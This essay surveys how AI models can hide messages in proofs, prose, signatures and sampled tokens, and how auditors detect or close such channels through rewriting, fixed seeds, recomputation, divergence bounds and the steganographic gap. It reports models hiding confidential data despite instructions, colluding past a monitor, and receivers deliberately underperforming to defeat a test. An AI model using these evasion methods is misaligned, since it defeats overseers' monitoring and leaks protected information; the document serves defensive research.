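A rewriter protects only the outputs it rewrites. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, hid messages of one to four bits in the synonyms of 104 responses from two small language models. When another model rewrote every response, the receiver could fully recover only one of the 104 messages. They then rewrote only the responses that a detector flagged, as an operator might to leave ordinary text alone. With the detector set to raise few false alarms, rewriting stopped one message and the other 103 got through. A more sensitive setting stopped 72 but also altered 35 of 104 clean responses.

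The weak point was the detector, which hardly noticed the synonyms. It did much better on a second method that used token probabilities, catching 51 of 104 messages at the strict setting. A sender can take advantage of such differences by switching methods after a failure. In a further test with 48 responses, senders that did this delivered 19 bits per round instead of 10, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Dimgba and Williams point out that failing to recover a whole message doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

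Rewriting everything avoids the detector problem, but a rewriter can still preserve too much. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* includes instructions for a paraphraser to keep every fact and replace all the wording, sentence structure and formatting. If the original gives a figure as "roughly 37%", the new version must give the same figure with the same uncertainty. If the producer could defensibly have written 36%, 37% or 38%, its choice survives the rewrite and can still carry part of a hidden message. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that choices above the level of wording survive paraphrasing better than word choices do, and that telling the paraphraser what to flatten closes much of this channel.

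A language model that does the rewriting can also be manipulated by instructions in the text it receives. Metere tells his model to treat the text strictly as data, but accepts that it could still follow a clever enough instruction. A fixed program with no language model doesn't have this weakness, which is a reason to prefer one for proofs and code.

Rejections can also carry information. If the rewriter fails on some valid proofs, the producer can submit one of them deliberately. In the sample proof, this adds a fifth outcome to the four strategies and raises the capacity from 2 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

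An auditor can find many of these faults by making equivalent versions of one output and sending each through the rewriter. For a proof, the auditor can shuffle the lemmas, change the names and replace tactics with others that also work. The results should be identical byte for byte, and any difference points to a choice the producer still has. Another quick check is to run the rewriter on its own output. If the second pass changes anything, the form isn't standard, because the original file and its rewritten version are equivalent but produced different results. Both checks can miss kinds of variation the auditor didn't think of, so the test versions should cover every row of the inventory.

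## Taking random choices away from the producing system

Many producers make random choices as part of their normal work. A language model draws each token at random from its probabilities, and many digital signature schemes need a fresh random number for every signature. A dishonest producer can replace such a choice with one that carries a message. To prevent this, someone else has to supply the random numbers and check that the producer used them.

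Cryptographers faced this problem decades before AI systems wrote proofs. A digital signature is an early kind of verified output, because anyone with the public key can check it, but one message may have a vast number of valid signatures.

### Counting missiles with signed messages

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the American Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan relied on messages with digital signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could carry hidden data. Identifying one silo out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits, so even a small hidden channel could have given away a missile's position.

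Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how the country hosting such equipment would normally protect itself. The host receives a key, decrypts each message, and forwards it only if the text is what it expected. This check is not enough if two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same text, because the sender can give the receiver one extra bit by choosing which to send.

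A signature scheme by Taher ElGamal left much more room. A signed message in this scheme consists of three numbers of about equal length. By Simmons's count, a third of the bits carry the visible message, a third authenticate it, and a third are left over. A signer can use the leftover bits to hide a second message of the same length.

### The random number in a DSA signature

The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US federal standard from 1994, is a variant of ElGamal's scheme. It uses three public numbers p, q and g. The signer has a private key x and publishes gˣ mod p. To sign a message with hash h, the signer picks a random number k between 1 and q − 1 and computes

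r = (gᵏ mod p) mod q,

s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod q.

The signature is the pair (r, s). It passes verification for any k the signer picks, except the rare values that make r or s zero. The verifier never learns k, but a receiver who knows x can solve the second equation for k and read any message the signer hid in it.

For example, let p = 23, q = 11, g = 4, x = 3 and h = 5. Exactly eight values of k then give a valid signature. Choosing k = 2 gives (5, 10) and choosing k = 7 gives (8, 1), both correct for the same message. The choice among the eight can carry three bits, just as a choice among eight proofs could. In the original standard q is 160 bits long, so one signature can carry almost 160 bits. If the signer encrypts the hidden message before using it as k, the result looks like an ordinary random k.

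The receiver needs x to read this many bits, and anyone who knows x can also forge the signer's signatures. Without x, a receiver can get only a few bits per signature, because the signer has to try one k after another until the signature fits the message, and each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts.

### Unique signatures and reverse firewalls

The simplest remedy is a signature scheme in which each message has only one valid signature under a given public key. Some forms of RSA have this property. In these forms, the signature is a number that gives the message's hash when raised to a public power e modulo a public number N. If the key is well-formed, only one number does this, so the signer can choose only whether to sign. However, a signer that generates its own key can hide information in the key once, and a malformed key may allow several signatures per message.

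It isn't enough for a signer to always produce the same signature for the same message. Many DSA programs compute k from the private key and the message by a fixed rule, which protects them against faulty random-number generators. But a verifier without the private key can't tell whether the signer followed the rule, because a signature made with any other k also verifies.

In 2015 Giuseppe Ateniese, Bernardo Magri and Daniele Venturi studied signing software that an attacker has secretly modified. They proved that for a broad class of randomised schemes, a single random bit per signature lets the modified software leak the signing key undetected. They also proved that unique signatures resist all attacks in which the modified software still produces valid signatures almost every time. This condition is necessary because software that may fail can encode a message in the pattern of its failures.

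In the same year, Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed another remedy, the reverse firewall, a trusted intermediary that replaces the random part of whatever a machine sends out. It works with schemes that let anyone turn a valid signature into a random other signature on the same message without the private key. Suppose the signature depends on a digit r from 0 to 9, and the firewall can add a random digit t and keep the last digit of the sum. The result is equally likely to be any digit, whatever r was, so it reveals nothing about r.

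A firewall that holds no private key can't forge signatures, even if an attacker takes it over. But it could choose t to help the signer send a message, so the remedy works only if the firewall and the signer don't cooperate. DSA signatures can't be re-randomised this way, so the inspector would have to help generate k, much as the inspector and operator of an AI cluster could jointly generate the values for packet headers.

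A trusted program can act as a reverse firewall for parts of a proof. In the sample proof with ten independent lemmas, shuffling the lemmas at random removes the same 21.8 bits as sorting them. Sorting is usually better, because anyone can repeat it and get the same file.

### A seed the model cannot choose

The program that draws a language model's tokens generates its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. If the weights, prompt, settings and seed are fixed, only one output should be possible, so a verifier can rerun the model and compare the outputs. Always choosing the most probable token removes the need for a seed, but it also removes the variety that a prover may need when its first attempts fail.

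The table shows how the cryptographic remedies carry over.

| Remedy | Signatures | Language models | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow one valid output | Unique signature scheme | Fixed seed and exact recomputation | The producer did not choose the key, weights, prompt or seed to carry a message |
| Replace the random part afterwards | Reverse firewall | Trusted program that shuffles or rewrites | The intermediary does not cooperate with the producer |
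| Supply randomness from outside | Jointly generated k | Public, joint or certified random seed | The producer cannot influence the seed, and someone checks that it used it |

Seeds can come from a public beacon, such as the one run by the US standards agency NIST, which publishes a new 512-bit random value every minute. A rule has to fix in advance which value each request will use, or the producer can wait for one that suits it. Two parties who distrust each other can instead generate the seed jointly, although either party may refuse to reveal its part if it dislikes the result, forcing another round.

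Certified randomness comes with evidence that nobody could have fixed it in advance. In a Bell test, two separated devices measure entangled particles, and their results can be correlated in a way that prearranged results could not be. Researchers at NIST used such a test in 2018 to generate 1,024 random bits. The evidence relies on physical assumptions, mainly that no signal travels faster than light.

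The source of the seed matters little if the producer can retry. If it picks among outputs from 1,024 seeds, its choice can carry ten bits, and the chosen output still passes recomputation with its own seed. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a limit on retries, a record of them, and settings that the producer can't change. If an AI agent writes its own prompts, an auditor must also recompute the whole chain of prompts and outputs, because the agent can get a new random draw by rewording a prompt.

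### Detecting the theft of model weights

Rinberg and colleagues tested recomputation against an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model and wants to steal the weights. The attacker can change every answer the server sends, and an outside accomplice can submit any questions. The defenders have a separate verification server and a complete, tamper-proof log, and they choose which answers to check at random and in secret. The threat model excludes leaks through timing and other side channels.

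The threat model lets the outside accomplice choose seeds, but an appendix requires that no adversary can influence them. An auditor should require the stricter condition, because a server that chooses its own seeds can send a message without producing any suspicious tokens.

The verification server feeds the logged prompt and answer through the model in one pass. This gives the probabilities at every position, which the server uses to work out the token that the seed should have produced at each position. Processing finished text this way typically has 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating it. The operator can also check only a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

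Checking a sample of answers works well for protecting model weights, because stealing them takes a huge number of answers. But a password fits in one answer, and an operator who checks 1% of answers will miss that one 99 times out of 100. To protect small secrets, the verifier has to check every answer before it is released.

Honest servers don't always produce the expected token, so the verifier needs some tolerance. For each token, it estimates how likely small numerical errors are to have produced it under the given seed. If that likelihood is above a threshold, the token counts as safe. Otherwise, it counts as suspicious if it is among the model's top few choices and dangerous if it is not. The team then calculated the most an attacker could send, counting log₂ n bits for each position where the verifier would accept n different tokens.

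The tests used 500 chat prompts, answers of up to 500 tokens, and four open models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B). For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the unrestricted amount. An attacker who could otherwise steal a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days.

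The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.01% would flag about 5% of honest 500-token answers, and a rate of 1% would flag more than 99%.

Small secrets can still leak at the lower rate. A free choice of token can carry about 16 bits, and 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits. At this rate, leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take 1,600 tokens. This is the worst case, and an attacker might leak much less per token.

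### Why honest runs disagree

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers as they add them. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model adds millions of numbers for each token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the probabilities. If two tokens are almost tied, this small change can determine which one is chosen.

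Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced most of the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The lab gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

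A dishonest server could send up to 6.3 bits by choosing freely among those 80 answers, and no verifier could rule out that the answer came from an honest rounding error. If the server also had to match how often an honest server gives each answer, the entropy limit would allow only about 0.07 bits at the choice between Queens and New York City.

Such forks are rare. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched when the seed was shared. Where tokens didn't match, there were usually only two or three alternatives. The rate depends heavily on the setup. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and found more than one continuation at about 5% of the points in the answers. With a Llama model on their own machines, the figure was 0.2%.

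An attacker can hide among honest mismatches by changing only a few tokens in each answer. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, examined how to combine evidence from many answers, a question the 2025 study had left open. They first tried a rule that raises an alarm as soon as a dangerous token appears. It flagged 98% to 100% of honest sequences of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by a server that didn't know the seed, because that server used only tokens among the model's top choices.

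Their own test looks for mismatches where the seed clearly favoured another token, since rounding errors rarely cause those. An evidence score starts at 1, grows when such mismatches occur more often than in trusted traffic, and triggers an alarm at 200. If the trusted traffic remains representative, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. An accomplice who sends unusual prompts could break that condition.

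The test flagged no honest sequences. It caught every attack by a server that didn't have the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Servers that had the seed were harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B the test always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never detected one of 0.030. At 0.030 bits per token, 250 answers carry about 2,100 bits, enough for sixteen 128-bit keys.

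Keeping the seed from the server therefore helps. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having a trusted system release the randomness for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one. They also derive a bound of roughly 0.02 bits per token for a simpler arrangement, in which the server has time to try only a limited number of continuations. This bound assumes that 2% of positions, scattered at random, allow two tokens, but an attacker may be able to find prompts with more such positions.

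### The cost of an exact match

If honest runs always matched bit for bit, the verifier could reject any mismatch. Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs on fixed hardware by using calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, 1,000 answers to the same prompt about Richard Feynman were all identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds using the standard routines.

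The slowdown from making outputs reproducible has since shrunk. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes in advance the few settings through which the batch affects the choice of routine. On two models, each token took 4% to 17% longer than with standard settings, while the built-in deterministic modes of two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *Vosti* (2026) presents a serving system with machine-checked proofs that batching, caching and scheduling don't change the results for a fixed model and configuration. Another option is to compute with whole numbers, because the order in which they are added doesn't change the sum. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses this method and reports identical results on different machines, provided the batching and execution schedule is the same.

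*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) leaves the standard routines in place. The operator records the hardware, the software and the batch size at each step, and the verifier repeats the calculation under the same conditions. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA processors on an ordinary CPU. The work is meant for agreements between rival states, a setting much like the one in which Simmons found his channel.

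An operator may still be free to choose the batch size, even if it is recorded. If two tokens are nearly tied, and one wins in a batch of four and the other in a batch of eight, the operator can choose the token by choosing the batch size. The verifier will get an exact match either way. An auditor should require a fixed rule for batch sizes, or routines whose results don't depend on them.

Recomputation also requires a verifier who holds the weights. A cryptographic proof can avoid this but is very slow to produce. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), one run of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 took about 13.9 hours, most of it spent generating a record of the calculation in whole numbers. The proof covered a sample of five of the record's 163 parts. Checking it took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights.

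### Dalrymple's divergence bound

Recomputation ties the producer to one output but does not limit how the producer's behaviour depends on a secret. In his 2024 discussion of standard forms, David Dalrymple proposed a limit on that dependence for tasks with too many correct behaviours to merge or count. He would limit the relative entropy between the producer and a neutral distribution, which is a kind of average over all correct behaviours.

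Let Q be the neutral distribution, which must not depend on the secret S, and let P_s be the producer's distribution when the secret is s. If X is the output, then

I(S; X) ≤ average over s of D(P_s ‖ Q).

The left side is the information that the output reveals about the secret. The right side equals that information plus the divergence between the producer's average behaviour and Q, and a divergence can't be negative. So if the producer never departs from Q by more than ε bits, each output leaks at most ε bits on average.

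Suppose there are eight proofs and Q gives each a probability of 1/8. A producer that always delivers the proof matching a three-bit secret has a divergence of 3 bits. If it delivers the matching proof only a quarter of the time, and each of the other seven equally often the rest of the time, the divergence is about 0.08 bits. A thousand outputs of this second kind could leak up to 83 bits.

Dalrymple suggested building the producer as a GFlowNet, a neural network that learns to sample options in proportion to a score instead of searching for the best one. The network would draw its random numbers from a certified source. He hoped to derive either a strict bound on the divergence or an estimate that holds with high probability, but he had not worked out all the details.

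He also expected computing time to grow as the permitted leakage ε shrinks, by a factor such as log(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. He thought it might be feasible to keep leakage to about one bit per sentence, so 1,000 sentences could leak 1,000 bits. He thought this might support a "not 1GB" guarantee but no tighter one. Such a guarantee would protect the weights of a large model, but not a password.

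A bound on the average also permits rare large leaks. With a limit of 0.01 bits per output, a producer could follow Q almost always and send a 20-bit message in one output out of 2,000. An auditor who can't accept that needs to limit the ratio of the producer's probability to Q's for every output. Q is also hard to construct, because nobody can list all the correct proofs of a typical theorem. A trusted model could stand in for Q, but a more capable producer will find proofs that the trusted model almost never writes, so its divergence will be large even if it sends no hidden messages.

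### A tendency stored in the weights

An exact match shows that this model, given this prompt and seed, produced this output, but not why it produced one valid proof rather than another. Suppose a model has learned in training to use induction when its prompt contains one kind of confidential fact, and contradiction when it contains another. The verification server runs the same weights on the same prompt and gets the same proof, so every token matches, but the proof still reveals which kind of fact was in the prompt.

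Rinberg and colleagues state this limit of their scheme, which protects against a server that tampers with a model's answers but not against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. A unique signature has the same weakness if an attacker chose the key. Recomputation replaces trust in the server with trust in the weights and the training that produced them.

An auditor can test for such a habit by changing the confidential fact, keeping the theorem and the seed the same, and checking whether the proof changes. Passing this test would not make the proofs neutral, because a model with no secret in its prompt still writes in its own way. Even honestly sampled outputs can pass the model's traits on to another model trained on them.

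## Testing whether a message still gets through

After adding defences, an auditor has to test the residual channel, meaning whatever the producer can still influence. Recovering a hidden message shows that the channel is open, but failing to recover one doesn't show that it is closed, because the sender and receiver may know something that the tester doesn't.

### Whether a checker can read what a receiver reads

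One could object that testing whether a message still gets through should be easy, because a checker as capable as the receiver should be able to read any message the receiver can.

The objection is right if the encoding relies only on common knowledge. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 hid 50 short messages in drawings. New sessions of the same model could read some of them without a scheme agreed in advance, and so could other companies' models. *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read 44 of the 50, so a checker running that model would have caught most of them.

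The objection fails if the sender and receiver share a secret key. If they encrypt a one-bit message with a random key bit that they use only once, any checker without the key will find 0 and 1 equally likely, however intelligent it is and whatever it reads.

Shared experience can also work as a key. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some of today's strongest models can hide confidential information in ordinary-looking messages and read it, without an agreed code and despite instructions not to disclose it. In their main experiment, only the sender knew which of four network connections was malicious. Each round, the sender summarized a public report, the receiver chose a connection to block, and both learned whether the choice was right. After 60 rounds, receivers chose correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A monitor that saw each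 message but not the pair's history approved every final message. When the researchers removed the receivers' history, they chose correctly only 26.2% of the time, so a checker would have needed that history as well as the ability to decode the messages.

Two copies of a model also share weights, and therefore undocumented tendencies that a checker built on a different model may not recognise. An auditor with access to the weights can use another copy as the checker, but that copy may not report what it decodes. The objection therefore holds only if the checker has everything the receiver uses to decode the message and honestly reports what it decodes.

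### Comparing outputs with honest ones

The oldest kind of test looks for outputs that differ statistically from honest ones. Suppose an honest producer uses each of two tactics half the time, and the auditor wants to know whether a suspect producer uses the first one 60% of the time. The auditor starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) whenever the first tactic appears, and multiplies it by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) whenever the second does. The auditor concludes that the producer favors the first tactic if the score reaches 1,000, and that it doesn't if the score falls to 1/1,000.

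This procedure gives the wrong answer at most about 0.1% of the time in either case, and it takes about 340 outputs on average. If the shift is real, each output adds an average of 0.029 bits of evidence, and a score of 1,000 requires about 10 bits. An auditor who must choose the number of outputs in advance needs about 940 for the same error rates.

Detecting a shift from 50% to 51% takes about 34,000 outputs, because a shift one-tenth the size of the one from 50% to 60% needs roughly a hundred times as much data. Testing many features also increases the number of outputs needed. An auditor who tests 1,000 features of an honest producer, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, should expect one false alarm. Raising the alarm threshold from 1,000 to a million makes a false alarm unlikely, but detecting the shift from 50% to 60% then takes about 690 outputs.

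A well-encrypted message may cause no shift. If the producer encrypts its message and sends one bit with each choice of tactic, each tactic still appears half the time. The same 340 outputs could then carry 340 bits, and the test would almost always report no shift. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 148 ways to hide messages in text and 60 countermeasures, describes a move from rules of thumb to methods with provable security.

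The test also needs a trustworthy sample of honest outputs. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Usman Anwar and colleagues, points out that collecting one is circular for a model's written reasoning, because choosing honest examples requires already knowing which ones contain hidden messages. A sample from another model may not help, since normal reasoning varies greatly between models.

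An auditor who controls the producer's inputs can avoid this problem by changing only the secret and checking whether the proof changes, as in the test for learned habits. This works even if the message is encrypted, because different secrets must produce different files when the key stays the same and the receiver can always decode the message. The test can still miss a producer that sends messages only under conditions the auditor hasn't reproduced.

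In live traffic, most alarms may be false even if the detector is good. Suppose one output in 10,000 carries a message, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Then 10,000 outputs will produce about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one.

A single score can also hide a detector's weak points. Dimgba and Williams's detector scored a text with a hidden message above a clean one 90% of the time overall, but only 73% of the time when the message was hidden in the choice of synonyms. Its F1 score, which combines missed messages and false alarms, was 0.893. Flagging every text would have scored 0.857, because three-quarters of the test texts contained messages.

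### Training a decoder

An auditor can also measure a channel by trying to build a receiver for it. The auditor gives the producer a random secret for each theorem, such as the result of a coin toss, and collects the outputs after all the defences have run. The auditor then trains a decoder to guess the secret from the output. Testing the decoder on new theorems shows whether it has learned a code or only memorised examples.

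Let S be the secret, X the delivered output and Ŝ the decoder's guess. The decoder learns about S only through X, so

I(S; Ŝ) ≤ I(S; X).

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains that under this rule, the data-processing inequality, processing a signal can't add information to it. The decoder's success rate therefore gives a lower bound on the leak. If it guesses a fair coin toss correctly 90% of the time, each output leaks at least 0.53 bits; at 60%, at least 0.029 bits. At 50%, the lower bound is zero, which leaves open whether the outputs leak anything.

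Small samples can make a useless decoder look successful. With 20 secrets, each chosen by a coin toss, the simplest estimate of mutual information averages about 0.04 bits even if the decoder guesses at random. Metere uses a standard adjustment, the Miller–Madow correction, which subtracts roughly that amount.

Small samples can also miss rare leaks. If one output in ten reveals the secret, a test of 20 outputs has a 12% chance of including no leaks. If an auditor tests n outputs and finds no leak, the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate is about 3/n, so lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 outputs with no leaks.

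The decoder needs whatever the real receiver would have, including any key. When testing a defence, the auditor can write the encoder, choose the key and give it to the decoder. This shows whether the defence destroys that particular encoding. When testing a suspect producer, the auditor doesn't know the key, and a decoder without it may fail on every output even though the real receiver can decode them all.

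If a decoder succeeds, the auditor should check where it gets its information. Dineen and colleagues gave the receiver a message that the sender had written about a different connection, and the receiver followed this substitute in all 160 decisions. When they gave it the same standard reply each time, it chose correctly in only 27.5% of decisions. The public report was the same throughout, so these controls show that the information came from the sender's wording.

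### The steganographic gap

An auditor can measure how much a message helps the receiver instead of trying to decode it. Anwar and colleagues compare the receiver with a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both agents attempt the same "auditing task" with and without the suspect output. The task might be answering questions, scored, for example, by the percentage of correct answers.

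Let R₀ be the receiver's best expected score without the output and R₁ its best expected score with it. Let C₀ and C₁ be the same scores for the comparison agent. The steganographic gap is

Δ = (R₁ − R₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

and the normalised gap is Δ/(R₁ − R₀), provided that the output helps the receiver.

Suppose the auditing task is to guess a confidential yes-or-no fact, and both agents are right 50% of the time without the proof. With the proof, the receiver is right 80% of the time and the comparison agent 56%. The receiver gains 30 percentage points and the comparison agent gains 6, a gap of 24 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 24/30 = 0.8, so the comparison agent misses 80% of the benefit the receiver gets from the proof.

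An auditor should report both numbers, because gains of 1 point and 0.2 points would also give a normalised gap of 0.8. The margin of error depends on the number of questions. If each of the four accuracies came from a separate set of 100 questions, the margin of error on the 24-point gap would be about 19 points. With 1,000 questions in each set, it would be about 6 points.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on reasoning in which they had deliberately hidden information. In one experiment, they gave the receiver a model's original reasoning and the comparison agent a version with some of the words in cipher. As they enciphered more of the words, from none to all, the normalised gap rose from 0 to 1.

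In another experiment, models were trained to use private code words while keeping track of coin flips. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the comparison agent knew none of the code words, 0.29 when it knew half of them, and about zero when the two agents were identical. Giving the comparison agent more time to think also reduced the gap, because it worked out the code more often.

The gap measures how private a message is, so it can be zero even when the output leaks information. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The trained model then used the summaries to predict the lender's decision, which depended on nationality in this artificial dataset. A model without this training predicted the decision just as accurately, at about 88%, so there was no positive gap. Any capable reader could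 pick up the tone. An auditor who wants to keep a fact confidential should therefore also check the receiver's own gain.

For example, one of their defences was a paraphraser trained to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the hidden content readable to the comparison agent. This helps someone monitoring the reasoning, but the information still reaches the receiver.

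### How the gap can mislead

The choice of comparison agent affects the result. If the comparison agent is less capable than the receiver, it may miss information that nobody has hidden, and the gap will be too large. If it benefits more from ordinary explanations than the receiver does, the gap can be negative. Anwar and colleagues recommend using several comparison agents. If a gap remains with very capable ones, a difference in ability is less likely to explain it.

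The gap can depend on more than the comparison agents' ability. In one test, Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. The gap was smaller with comparison agents based on GPT-4.1 than with ones based on the newer GPT-5. Agents from the sender's model family may find its code easier to read, although the researchers also suggest that stricter safeguards in the newer models could explain the difference.

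The auditing task has to be one that the hidden information would help with. A 128-bit encryption key hidden in a proof won't help anyone answer questions about the theorem, so the gap on those questions will be zero. A single bit indicating whether to approve a payment could produce a large gap if the task is to make that decision. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of auditing tasks, someone could construct a hidden message that leaves the gap at zero on all of them. Adding tasks still helps, because fewer messages can then go undetected.

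An audit can also miss a message because the receiver lacks the context needed to use it. Suppose a hidden bit means "do the same as the flag" or "do the opposite of the flag", where the flag is a random yes-or-no setting that the receiver sees only after deployment. The receiver can't use the bit to decide what to do during the audit, but once it sees the flag, the bit determines its action.

A receiver that knows about the test could also perform badly on purpose. If the receiver in the proof example answered only 56% of the questions correctly, its gain would be 6 points and the gap would disappear. But the receiver has to know roughly how well the comparison agent will do, so keeping that agent's identity secret makes this harder. The test also requires outputs that the auditor can replay safely, and it misses messages whose effects appear only after it ends.

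On the other hand, the gap can reveal messages that no statistical test could find, because it doesn't depend on the outputs looking unusual. Two agents may read the same ordinary-looking proof and still act differently because only one has the key.

To look for hidden content in reasoning, Anthropic has trained one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on paraphrases, then compared their performance. Anwar and colleagues note that similar performance doesn't rule out hidden content, since the paraphrases may preserve it or the base model may fail to learn to decode it. A difference in performance isn't conclusive either, because the paraphraser may have removed useful reasoning steps.

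### Tests of defences

Defence tests published in 2026 show how much the result can depend on the test's design. Before running any defence, Dimgba and Williams checked that each hidden message could be read. They discarded 57 of the 480 planned messages because the text had no suitable place for the message or the encoding failed. Without this check, they could have counted encoding failures as successes for the defence.

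Their results also show why the number of bits a decoder returns is a poor measure of leakage. In one of the two main types of text they tested, no complete message survived random rewriting, but the decoder still returned 1,968 bits that they could compare with the originals. About 54% were correct. This would be strong evidence of a leak if the bits were independent, but many came from the same messages or from repeated rewrites of one text, so Dimgba and Williams didn't treat it as proof.

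Random rewriting usually destroys a synonym message, but a sender that can repeat the message has a better chance of getting it through. In a test of 104 messages, each put through three separate rewrites, messages survived only 10 of the 312 rewrites (about 3%), but seven of the 104 messages (about 7%) survived at least one.

Averages can also understate the damage that rewriting does to ordinary text. In another part of the study, a detector triggered rewriting for 16 of 48 clean responses. All 48 averaged 0.987 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, but that average includes the 32 responses that hadn't changed. The 16 rewritten responses averaged 0.960, and this score doesn't show whether every fact survived.

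A fixed message is also easier to disrupt than communication between a sender and receiver that can adapt. Dineen and colleagues took pairs that had already learned to communicate and paraphrased the sender's final messages. The receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. By the formula for noisy messages, the minimum information each message must have carried fell from 1.89 bits to 0.14. But when they paraphrased every message from the first round onward, all three pairs they tested still learned to communicate. A test that adds paraphrasing only at the end would not detect this adaptation.

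The choice of models also matters. With the same receiver, GPT-5.6 Terra as sender reached 96.2%, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna stayed near chance at 21.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 3.8%, but the researchers counted blocked messages as errors, and the monitor had blocked 90% of its final messages. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether a receiver could have understood those messages.

### Choosing a test and reporting it

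The best place to start depends on the output:

| Output | Test to start with | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Change only the secret and compare the rewritten files | Messages sent only under untested conditions |
| Code | Do the same for the source and for the program's behaviour, then train a decoder on both | Differences on inputs that nobody tried |
| Prose | Measure the steganographic gap on several tasks, and test pairs of models that can adapt | Information that is irrelevant to those tasks |

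An auditor can compare proofs directly because rewriting can reduce them to a few choices, such as the four strategies in the sample proof. The auditor can then see whether the strategy changes with the secret. Programs also have to be run and tested, because two programs with similar source code can return different results on a rare input. Prose has no standard form and changes easily with the prompt, so comparing files would flag a lot of harmless variation.

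All these tests check for a receiver that reads the output. If the receiver is a future training run, the auditor also has to train a student model and examine its behaviour or internal activity.

Yan and colleagues count 23 measures used to evaluate hidden messages in text, so a claim that a defence is "97% effective" means little on its own. A test report should state:

- what the secret was and how many bits it contained
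- which models served as sender and receiver, and what key, history or weights they shared
- whether the encoding worked before the defences ran, and whether the sender could adapt to them
- how many outputs the auditor tested, including blocked and failed ones
- the result for each channel, with its margin of error and the result expected from guessing
- how often the defences changed clean outputs, and how much
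- the calculated limit on capacity next to the measured leak.

For example, suppose an auditor gives a producer a random one-bit secret with each of 3,000 theorems. Rewriting the proofs removes every choice the producer made except which of four strategies to use. A decoder then guesses the secret correctly 50.4% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of 1.8 points. Even at the top of that range, its guesses would contain about 0.0014 bits of information per proof, but the calculated limit for four strategies is 2 bits per proof. The report should give both figures, because the smaller one applies only to this decoder and this producer's behaviour during the test.

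## Training a model on verified outputs

A model trained on verified outputs can pick up information from them even if no producer meant to send any. Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and keep only the outputs that a checker accepts. The student learns how to produce valid outputs and also which valid outputs the teacher tends to produce. In some experiments, students also acquired traits unrelated to the task.

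### What a validity filter leaves in place

Let P(x) be the probability that the teacher writes output x, and let V be the valid set. If a developer discards every invalid output, each valid one appears in the training set with probability

P(x | V) = P(x) / P(V).

Dividing by P(V) scales the probability of every valid output equally, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. Suppose a teacher proves a theorem by induction in 45% of its attempts and by contradiction in 15%, and fails in the other 40%. Filtering removes the failures and leaves a training set with 75% induction and 25% contradiction, which is the same three-to-one ratio as before. A better checker can't change this ratio, because both kinds of proof are correct.

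Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the student to make the training examples as probable as possible. With enough data, the student does this best by reproducing P(x | V), including the preference for induction. The same happens when a prover trains on its own accepted proofs, where teacher and student are versions of the same model.

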